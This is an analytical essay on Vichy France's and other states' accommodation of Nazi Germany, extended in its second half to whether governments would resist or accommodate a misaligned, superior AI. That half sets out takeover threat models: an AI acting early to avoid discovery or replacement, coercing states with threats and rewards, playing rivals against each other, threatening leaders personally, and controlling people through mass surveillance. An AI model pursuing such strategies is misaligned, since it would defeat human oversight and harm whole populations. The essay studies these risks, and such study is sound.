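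The argument that accommodation saved lives can hold even if leaders did not care about Jews. Some thought that handing over their own citizens would humiliate the state, while others took bribes. Romania's dictator, Ion Antonescu, imposed a special tax on Jews and so had a financial reason to keep them in the country. In February 1943 Bulgaria agreed to hand over roughly 20,000 Jews. It delivered about 11,400, all from land it had taken from Greece and Yugoslavia, and kept nearly 50,000 in Bulgaria itself.

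Hungary is the most useful case because it allows a comparison of the same country before and after German occupation. It was a German ally until its leaders tried to leave the war, and German troops occupied it on 19 March 1944. By Hollander's count, Hungary had lost 63,000 of its 825,000 Jews before that day and lost another 618,000 afterwards.

This fits his theory, but less closely than it appears from the numbers. Hungarian gendarmes carried out most of the roundups in 1944, after the head of state had appointed a new government under German pressure. Hungary still had a native administration, but the country had lost its bargaining position, and the men now in charge of the police were eager to help the Germans.

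In Hollander's own table, Slovakia and Croatia had their own governments yet lost 80 and 75 percent of their Jews. A government could use its leverage to protect Jews, but it could also want them gone. In Belgium, where the cabinet had left, General Eggert Reeder of the military administration wanted to avoid unrest and persuaded Himmler to exempt the roughly 4,000 Jews with Belgian citizenship from deportation, an exemption that lasted until September 1943. Fear of public reaction could therefore restrain the Germans even without a government to bargain with them.

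### The police agreement of July 1942

In late June 1942 Adolf Eichmann, who was based in Berlin and organised the deportations, planned to take 40,000 Jews from France. The 7,400 German policemen there could hardly do this alone, but France had about 100,000 policemen of its own. Karl Oberg, the new head of the SS and police in France, offered the French police more autonomy in the occupied zone if they helped.

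René Bousquet, the head of Vichy's police, met Oberg and his colleagues in Paris on 2 July. According to the German minutes on PHDN, a French website about the Holocaust and its denial, they agreed not to arrest French Jews "for the moment". Bousquet said he was ready to have foreign Jews arrested throughout France, including the unoccupied zone, in whatever numbers the Germans wished.

The cabinet discussed the matter the next day. In EHRI's *Quote from the minutes of French cabinet meeting of July 3, 1942*, a speaker, apparently Laval, distinguished French Jews from the "derelicts" Germany had sent. He said the Germans meant to create a Jewish state in eastern Europe and that it would be no dishonour to send foreign Jews there one day.

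On 16 and 17 July the Paris police sought 35,000 people and arrested 12,884, according to the historian Laurent Joly in CNRS News' *The Vel d'Hiv Roundup*. The Germans had wanted 28,000 arrests. They let French policemen make them partly to preserve the fiction that the force was independent, according to USHMM's *The Vélodrome d'Hiver (Vél d'Hiv) Roundup*. Germany had at first agreed to exclude children under sixteen, but Laval proposed taking them with their parents, and the police arrested about 4,000 children. Most of the children on the police lists were French citizens because they had been born in France, so the distinction between French and foreign Jews had failed within two weeks of the agreement. In August Vichy handed over more than 10,000 people from the unoccupied zone.

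In early September, after bishops in the south had protested from the pulpit and the United States had applied pressure, Laval told the Germans that Vichy would not continue the large-scale arrests for now. Oberg did not use the thirty German trains available for October, because he wanted French factories working and French policemen hunting resisters. Himmler supported him against Eichmann. Gare de Bobigny's *The 'final solution' in occupied France* counts more than 37,000 people deported between mid-July and early November, after which no convoy left until February 1943.

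Vichy refused a second time in August 1943, when Pétain rejected a German plan to strip recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship so that they could be deported. The German police then worked without the French government, using small squads and paid informers. They kept arresting French and foreign Jews until the summer of 1944 but never managed roundups on the scale of 1942.

Laval's refusal in September 1942 is probably the best evidence about what Vichy could have done in July. Germany did not depose him or take over the French police. Vichy's defenders can answer that he was able to refuse because he had just handed over so many people. That may be partly true, but the Danish cabinet had made no such concession. Oberg gave way in September because he was short of men and needed French production, and both reasons also applied in July.

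### The shield and the sword

At his trial in 1945, Pétain told the French that if he could not be their sword, he had at least been their shield. Robert Aron gave the idea its best-known form in his history of Vichy, published in 1954. In the passage reprinted in *Robert Aron, morceaux choisis* (2022), he argues that France needed both Pétain and de Gaulle. In his view, Pétain stood for civic honour, which meant keeping a French government and protecting the people who had stayed, while de Gaulle stood for military honour, which never admits defeat. Aron thought the armistice was a lesser evil because its terms seemed almost enviable compared with what had happened to Poland, or even to the Netherlands and Belgium.

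Aron was Jewish, and Vichy's statute of October 1940 had made him, as he put it, a second-class Frenchman. He also owed a good deal to Jean Jardin, Laval's chief of staff, who received him at home near Vichy in November 1942 and offered to get him onto a plane to Algiers. Aron left convinced that most people on every side felt much the same about France. This may have led him to judge the regime more kindly than its files justified, though he called Laval's policy miserable and said the country had to disown it.

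His defence of Pétain concerned the armistice of June 1940. After the war, open supporters of Vichy adopted an extreme version of this defence, according to Horne's lecture notes in *The Paxton Revolution*. More recently, the French commentator Éric Zemmour has claimed that Vichy saved 75 percent of French Jews by sacrificing foreign ones. The Forward's *In an era of faux news lets set the record straight* describes historians attacking this claim. The figure is wrong, because 75 percent is the survival rate for all Jews in France, including foreigners.

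Jews with French citizenship survived more often than foreign Jews. They made up roughly half of France's Jewish population but about 24,500 of the 80,000 dead. About 15 percent of them died, compared with about 35 percent of foreign Jews. The dispute is over whether Vichy deserves credit for the difference.

Marrus and Paxton dispute the claim that Vichy's cooperation with Germany protected French Jews. Vichy's laws of 1940 and 1941 applied to French Jews as well as foreigners, and took away their jobs and property. Vichy made them register their addresses and later stamped their identity and ration cards with the word *Juif*. These measures made Jewish citizens easier to find when the Germans came for them. Marrus and Paxton also argue that Germany never put as much effort into deporting Jews from France as from Hungary because it counted on French help. Because France had so many places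 to hide, they think historians should ask why so many Jews there died, rather than why so many survived.

The historian and rabbi Alain Michel accepted in a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books that Vichy was antisemitic and an accomplice to murder, but argued that it tried to limit the deportations and succeeded, mainly for French citizens. Paxton replied that Vichy "simply made things worse". He said that Michel was projecting the refusals of 1942 and 1943 back onto the regime's first years, and that Vichy had tried to protect citizens late, with limited effect and mostly for the sake of its sovereignty.

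Paxton is right about the early laws, and the officials who conducted a census of Jews in 1941 cannot claim to have been shielding them. But Paxton and Michel are partly answering different questions. Paxton compares what Vichy did with what the Germans could have done without its help, while Vichy's defenders compare it with what would have happened if France had been governed like the Netherlands. Vichy could have left Jews less safe than a passive French government would have, but safer than a German commissioner would have.

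### Why most Jews in France survived

The political scientist Jacques Semelin objects that this argument leaves out the rest of French society. *The Notion of Social Reactivity*, which draws on his research, calls the survival of three quarters of the Jews in France a blind spot in the history of the Holocaust there. The abstract of his *La survie des Juifs en France* lists geographic, social, cultural and political factors behind their survival, which changed during the war. Many Jews had scattered through the countryside, especially in the unoccupied zone. They were harder to find there than in a city or a camp, and non-Jewish neighbours helped them.

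Some of the conditions that helped Jews survive in France had nothing to do with Vichy's intentions. France is large and has mountains and borders with Spain and Switzerland. Until September 1943, Italy held part of the southeast and refused to hand over the Jews there. The unoccupied zone is harder for Vichy's critics to dismiss, since the armistice created it and Jews there never had to wear the yellow star because Vichy refused to impose it. Yet Vichy was also almost alone in Europe in delivering Jews to Germany from territory that German troops did not occupy.

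Semelin's explanation is more believable than any that credits one government or one virtue, but it includes so many factors that it is hard to say how much each contributed. Michel and Paxton, who agree on little else, both criticise him for generalising from a few cases that may not be typical. The political scientist Renée Poznanski, whose book was reviewed in Azure (2001), offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. She thinks the Germans were unusually slow to set up a deportation system in France.

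### What Germany took from France

Maurice Papon, a senior official in the Bordeaux prefecture, also claimed that he had stayed in office to soften the occupation. A French court later convicted him for his part in deporting about 1,500 Jews. Hollander, who interviewed Papon in 2004, concludes in *The Banality of Judgment* that more Jews did survive where such officials kept their posts. He still rejects the defence, because Germany kept these officials for their usefulness and their work supported German violence in other countries.

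Accommodation's usefulness to Germany is clearest in France's payments for the occupation. The armistice obliged France to pay for the occupying army, and Germany set the bill at 400 million francs a day. The Bank of France credited this sum to a German account, and the Germans used it to buy French goods, at an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by at least half. French farmers and engine makers received real francs, but the country as a whole received nothing for what it sold because its own central bank had supplied the money.

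The payments were at first more than the Germans could spend, so they cut the rate to 300 million francs in May 1941. They later raised it to 500 million as the war in Russia went badly. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, sets the yearly totals against French national output:

| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
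| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the total equals 111 percent of France's 1939 output, or 147 percent with the goods that German forces looted in 1940. White puts the reparations imposed on Germany after the First World War, which Hitler had denounced as ruinous, at 83 percent of a year's output. The French percentages may be somewhat too high, because official output figures omit a black market that could have been as large as 15 to 20 percent of GDP.

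Printing all the money Vichy handed over to Germany would have caused runaway inflation, so the finance ministry raised taxes and pushed banks into buying government bonds. Taxes covered 30 percent of the cost, bonds 36 percent and new money 34 percent. White thinks officials accepted this sacrifice because they expected France to live in a German-dominated Europe and wanted a sound currency when the war ended. In the meantime, official food rations fell as low as 1,200 calories a day.

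*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) uses a model of economic growth to estimate that France's payments to Germany required a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years. White calculates that the yearly cost would have been only 2.6 percent of GDP if France had been able to borrow the whole sum abroad on good terms and repay it slowly. But the war had cut France off from foreign lenders. The 2008 version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?*, calls its estimates a lower bound. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that the three economists thought the payments were probably close to the most a conqueror could extract while leaving a state intact.

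### Whether conquest pays, and how few Germans it took

The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a conqueror who is ruthless enough can profit from an industrial country. Modern societies produce a large surplus, and an occupier can make most people work because it can cut off the wages, rations and transport they depend on. Many people had believed that such conquests were no longer profitable, because factories need skilled and willing workers, who can strike, stall or break machines. Liberman's main cases included German rule in western Europe, Japan's empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe.

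French payments and police numbers both fit his argument well. Germany had about one policeman for every 5,400 inhabitants in France, one for every 4,600 in Belgium and one for every 1,900 in the Netherlands. The German army had many more men in these countries, but much of it was there to fight Britain or repel an invasion. White agrees that Germany needed few troops to keep control because most French people stayed passive.

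If Liberman is right, though, Vichy's cooperation added less to German revenue than the totals suggest, because Germany could have forced much of the same output from France under direct rule. White finds that Germany extracted roughly comparable amounts from the western countries it conquered and from its satellites in southern Europe, though it governed them very differently. Vichy's particular contribution may have been to spare Germany the men it would have needed to collect the money. Germany was short of men after 1941 and could send them to Russia instead.

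### What refusal would have brought

The verdict on Vichy's policy depends almost entirely on what one assumes would have happened if Vichy had refused to cooperate, which no one can observe. The table below applies three such assumptions to the 320,000 Jews in France.

| What might have happened instead | Deaths in France | Compared with the actual 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vichy stays in office, but its police and camps take no part, and the Germans catch only the people they caught anyway | 31,000 | 49,000 fewer |
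| Vichy leaves office, and the death rate matches Belgium's | 122,000 | 42,000 more |
| Vichy leaves office, and the death rate matches the Netherlands' | 237,000 | 157,000 more |

These cases are all speculative. In the first case, the Germans would probably have sent more police and caught some of the people the French police arrested. But large parts of France would have been much harder to search than the Netherlands, and French Jews might have gone into hiding sooner if Germans had been making the arrests. In *Table of Contents for Vichy France and the Jews*, Marrus and Paxton say that France's mixture of constraint and autonomy was unique, so comparisons with other countries "tell us little".

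That seems too pessimistic. The comparisons cannot give a number, but the events of September 1942 make the first alternative look more realistic than Vichy's defenders allow. A French government could stay in office, keep its police and decline to arrest people. The record does not show how long Germany would have tolerated such a government if it had also refused to pay.

The effect on the war is even harder to estimate. White finds it difficult to imagine how Germany could have fought on two fronts without the resources it took from occupied Europe. If French output helped keep Germany fighting into the spring of 1944, any lives that cooperation saved in France have to be weighed against deaths elsewhere. Hungary lost 618,000 Jews after March of that year, nearly twice as many as had ever lived in occupied France.

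## Whether people would accommodate or resist an overwhelmingly superior AI

Some writers on AI risk expect that governments may one day have to choose whether to resist or accommodate a misaligned AI, much as European governments did with Germany in 1940. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. If one became far stronger than any state, humanity might unite against it, or states and individuals might come to terms with it one after another.

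### The argument that states would give in one by one

The researcher Carl Shulman makes the fullest case for accommodation in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His scenario begins after developers have lost control of their AI systems without noticing. If those systems could safely wait, people would go on building automated factories and armies for them until the machines stopped taking orders, and nobody would need to surrender. Shulman's argument about surrender concerns an AI that acts earlier, perhaps because it risks being discovered or replaced by a newer system, and that still needs people.

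Shulman thinks a government facing such an AI would be in roughly the same position as one facing a hostile nuclear power. It could not simply switch off the computers, because the AI could do terrible harm in return. The AI could also spare people who surrendered and punish those who refused, while others watched and decided what to do.

The AI could also offer rewards. Countries behind in AI might give a great deal for the most advanced technology, and the AI could ask for workers and industrial sites in exchange. Some benefits would arrive at once, so these governments would not have to rely on promises alone. Each would also know that if it refused, a rival might accept. Shulman adds that the AI could put the same choice to leaders personally, by threatening their lives.

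A state may accept an AI's offer because it fears that somebody else will accept first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI makes an offer to each of two rival states. If both refuse, each keeps its independence, which is worth 6. If both accept, each gets 2. If only one accepts, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A state that trusts its rival to refuse should refuse too, since 6 is better than 4, but one that thinks its rival will probably accept does better by accepting. If the AI raises the reward for being the only one to accept from 4 to 7, accepting is better whatever the rival does, and both states end up with 2 when they could have had 6. Mutual trust might hold an alliance together against the first offer, but against the second the allies would also need some way to punish a member that accepted.

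States that competed to surrender might get very little in return. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between people and an AI. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement.

### The conquistadors and their allies

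Shulman supported his argument with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, an analogy that *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already developed at more length. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he led the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro, with 168 soldiers, took the Inca emperor hostage and gave orders through him, and the Spanish later ruled through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque used local conflicts to win allies around the Indian Ocean and seized strategic ports for Portugal, although some of his opponents had more cannon.

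Kokotajlo concludes that an AI takeover need not look like a war between humans and robots. One group of people might defeat another with the help of AI advisers, who might be in charge by the end. Spain's treatment of its allies fits this warning, since it broke its treaties with them and subjugated them too. The allies had fought for their own reasons, much as Vichy's ministers had theirs for going after the Popular Front.

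Kokotajlo acknowledged in the post that he was not a historian, that he had not studied the cases in detail, and that they prove nothing about AI. After readers objected that disease explained much of what happened, he restricted his claim to times of chaos, but he withdrew that restriction after reading three long histories.

He also denies having picked only successes, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But the Spanish needed far longer to subdue the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture, and the Portuguese mostly held ports and left the interior alone. The invaders benefited from divisions, which gave them allies, and from having a central government to take over. Germany likewise found it convenient to govern through existing ministries. Today's world has both many rival states and, inside most of them, a central administration.

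### People who might side with an AI by choice

The states Shulman describes give in out of fear or ambition. Other writers expect some people to support an AI out of conviction, like the wartime collaborationists. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, observes that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about. It predicts that ideologies will spread that relieve this discomfort by presenting the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

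A few people already act on behalf of AI systems in a small way. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes a search through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. The search found users posting for chatbot personas that claimed to be sentient and preached a quasi-religious doctrine about "The Spiral". *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a longer account of the same research, attributes the users' behaviour partly to altruism and partly to an inflated self-importance that the chatbots had encouraged.

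This is weak evidence for how people would act in a crisis. Posting on Reddit takes almost no effort or risk, and a search for such accounts cannot show how common they are. Collaborationists were also few in occupied Europe, and officials who disliked Germany were much more useful to it.

### Patel's objections and the case for a rally

Patel doubted that governments would behave as Shulman expected. He suggested that they would rather lose most of their population than lose all power to the AI, since its offers would obviously be a step towards taking over. Shulman replied that governments would instead see a choice between certain death now and a promise that might be true, and that they might hope to catch up later.

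The Danish surrender and Pétain's case for an armistice support Shulman's view. Most governments in their position went into exile instead, but an AI that threatened every country at once would leave them no safe country to flee to.

Patel also hoped that no government, not even China's or Russia's, would be foolish enough to help an AI build an army. Shulman shared the hope but thought the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could point out that it had never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, and that keeping humanity alive would require little of it. Patel partly supported Shulman's point when he mentioned how the British East India Company had allied with one Indian kingdom against another until it controlled the subcontinent.

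His last objection was that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten the United States with old weapons. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but failed to suppress the insurgents because of ethical, legal and reputational constraints. He thought an AI would be much better at controlling individuals, mainly through surveillance.

A little evidence from exercises suggests that officials would try to unite. The Real AI's *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. When the AI in the scenario openly went rogue, they shut it down internationally, but this took a few months and they still lost. The players knew that they were in an exercise about AI, and a real government would face pressures that an exercise cannot reproduce.

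To rally, people also need to know whom to rally against. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran an exercise four times in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The appropriate responses depended on who was responsible, and some were incompatible. The Dutch went on strike over sudden German acts but never over the gradual deportations. An AI that gained power gradually, through systems that people had installed themselves, might never commit a sudden act for people to rally against.

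Some writers expect a smaller disaster, which they call a "warning shot", to unite governments in time, but others doubt it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* cites COVID-19, which caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths but did not lead to adequate protection against the next pandemic. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post, is more hopeful. It says concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of that year, and argues that governments might act without a catastrophe.

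*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that humanity has essentially lost once a hostile superintelligence exists, and that any AI that blunders badly enough to give a warning must be much weaker. If that is right, people would not face a choice between resistance and accommodation, because they would have no opportunity to unite and no terms to accept.

### What surveys show about fear and trust

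Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent "very" and 35 percent "somewhat"). In the same poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

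These answers suggest that a government acting against a dangerous AI would have public support, at least at first. But AI is not among most people's main worries. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken around the beginning of June. In that survey, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

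How many people report this fear also depends on the question. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found in March 2026 that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether AI specifically could threaten human survival, which is easier to agree with. But its poll came six months later, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

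Surveys of trust suggest the opposite. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, runs online discussions called the Global Dialogues. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58 percent of participants in the fourth round, held in 2025, trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 percent trusted elected officials. The round had 1,052 participants in 68 countries, an average of about 15 per country, and included only people who could take part online.

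Two Collective Intelligence Project publications give different figures for trust in chatbots. *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which combines three survey rounds, puts it at 50 percent, and the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* puts it at 55 percent. About half is therefore a safer summary than 58 percent, which is the *Index*'s figure for people who trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Trust in the companies that make the chatbots was much lower, at about 34 percent.

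Trusting a chatbot with a personal question is also very different from wanting an AI to govern. In the Global Dialogues, 38 percent of respondents thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. Support was far lower when American researchers asked about specific decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as loans, hiring or parole.

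None of these surveys measured how people behave under threat. A poll of French opinion in 1941 would have been a poor guide to behaviour, since disliking Vichy's policies rarely led people to resist. Trust in chatbots is an even weaker guide, because today's users are judging a helpful product that has no power over them. That trust might make people more willing to believe an AI's promises, but nobody has tested this.

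There is little direct research on this question. Work from 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of essays, a few exercises and economic models, and the models are more about what an AI would do than what people would do.

### Hope of outside liberation

Shulman and Kokotajlo drew on the history of the conquistadors. Applying the record of occupied Europe to an AI, condition by condition, goes beyond what either argued, and the inference is only as good as the analogy between German occupation and a superior AI.

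The clearest difference is that people under German occupation could hope for liberation by the Allies, and this hope helped the French maquis grow in 1944. If an AI dominated the whole world, nobody outside its control would be left to send weapons, broadcast news or shelter a government in exile.

This points strongly towards accommodation. By the reasoning applied earlier to the French cabinet, someone who gives the AI a 95 percent chance of winning should resist only if what they would gain by resisting if the AI loses is more than 19 times what they would lose by resisting if it wins.

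The hope would be more realistic while some countries remained free, or if other AI systems were fighting on the human side. The Real AI's post asks whether beating a rogue superintelligence would mean handing power to those other systems. Lithuanians had a similar problem in 1944, when the Soviet army, which had occupied their country before, was driving out the Germans.

### Whether anyone could trust the AI's promises

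People would be more likely to resist an AI if they distrusted its promises. If they expected it to kill or dispossess them whatever they did, they would have as little reason to accommodate it as Polish leaders had to accommodate Germany.

Mohseni gives a general reason to distrust an AI that is growing stronger. It cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to impose terms that are better for itself. In the model, people who can still halt the AI's development do so when they expect the later terms to leave them worse off. They may halt it even when both sides could have gained from continuing, because the AI cannot commit to dividing the gains fairly.

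Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that an AI might treat people tolerably without any promise, out of self-interest. Suppose it can take everything people have at once, which is worth S, and then only a small amount s in each later period, because people have lost the means or the will to produce. Or it can take a moderate amount T in every period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values the next period compared with the present one. Taking the moderate amount is better for the AI when

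δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

With invented values of S = 10, T = 5 and s = 1, the AI taxes people instead of plundering them if its discount factor δ is at least 5/9 (about 0.56). Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it does not age and can survive as a backup. Germany's occupation charges on France were a heavy tax of this kind.

The argument works only while the AI wants what people produce. Thompson also concludes that punishing an AI this strong is never rational, but that follows from assuming that punishment always fails, so it is no evidence of how people would behave. In the model, people do have another option when the AI has only one chance to take what they have. They can produce just enough to live on until the AI pays in advance for more. This strike works because the model treats humanity as a single player, and competing groups like those Mohseni describes would undercut it.

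However, wartime leaders such as Laval and the Norwegian politicians who voted to suspend their king accepted promises on very little evidence. An AI could probably argue its case better than Hitler's envoys did. Its lack of credibility is therefore a weaker reason for people to resist in practice than it is in the models.

### The need for local labour and officials

Germany could not run western Europe without local policemen and officials, so it had a reason to offer terms. This dependence also gave the Danish cabinet leverage when it threatened to resign.

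At first an AI might be in a similar position, if it needed people to run power stations, make chips and build robots. It would then have reason to make attractive offers, and people could refuse to work. As it learned to do without them, it would have less reason to make such offers, and refusing to work would have less effect. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives up no more than the share of its output that depends on their cooperation. If it could produce 60 percent of that output alone, it would concede at most 40 percent of the available resources. If people need 20 percent to keep working and to be as well off as they were before AI, an exchange can benefit both sides only until the AI can produce 80 percent alone. After that, only people's remaining ability to damage the AI, or its concern for them, would keep them at their old standard of living.

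Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that human plotters could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems and would then no longer have to win supporters. A misaligned AI acting for itself would have the same advantage. Patel observed that conquerors have usually spared populations because the people accounted for much of a territory's value, and that an AI might not have this reason to spare them.

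An AI's need for human labour is therefore a reason to expect accommodation early on, but not later. This would make early accommodation especially dangerous. Dutch officials who kept the ministries running in 1940 did not make themselves unnecessary by doing so, but engineers who built automated factories for an AI might. An AI with no use for people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have.

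### Domestic divisions

Divisions among people may also make accommodation more likely. Shulman's states, which fear each other more than they fear an AI, resemble the French conservatives who feared Blum more than Germany. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. Someone in the first group might see an AI as protection against a human enemy.

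Fear of AI is also becoming more partisan in the United States. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were. If opposition to AI became one party's cause, the other party might be slower to oppose AI in a crisis. Safety standards have not become one party's cause, and 86 percent of Americans support them.

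### Surveillance

Surveillance would make resistance much harder than it was in the 1940s. Men who fled the French labour draft needed farmers who would hide them and policemen who would stop looking. Shulman argues that an AI in control of a territory could monitor everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of existing phones, and would have enough computing power to analyse what they recorded. It would not depend on policemen who might lose their nerve or change sides when the war turned.

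In the earlier example of ten people and their thresholds, if the AI stopped the first person before anyone else found out, the other nine would never act, however much they hated the AI. Constant observation would also give people a stronger reason to hide their opinions.

But surveillance on this scale helps the AI mostly after a government has surrendered or lost control of its territory, so it cannot explain why the government would give in. Shulman concludes that insurgency could not undo a takeover, and that people would have to prevent one much earlier, while they still controlled the computers the AI runs on.
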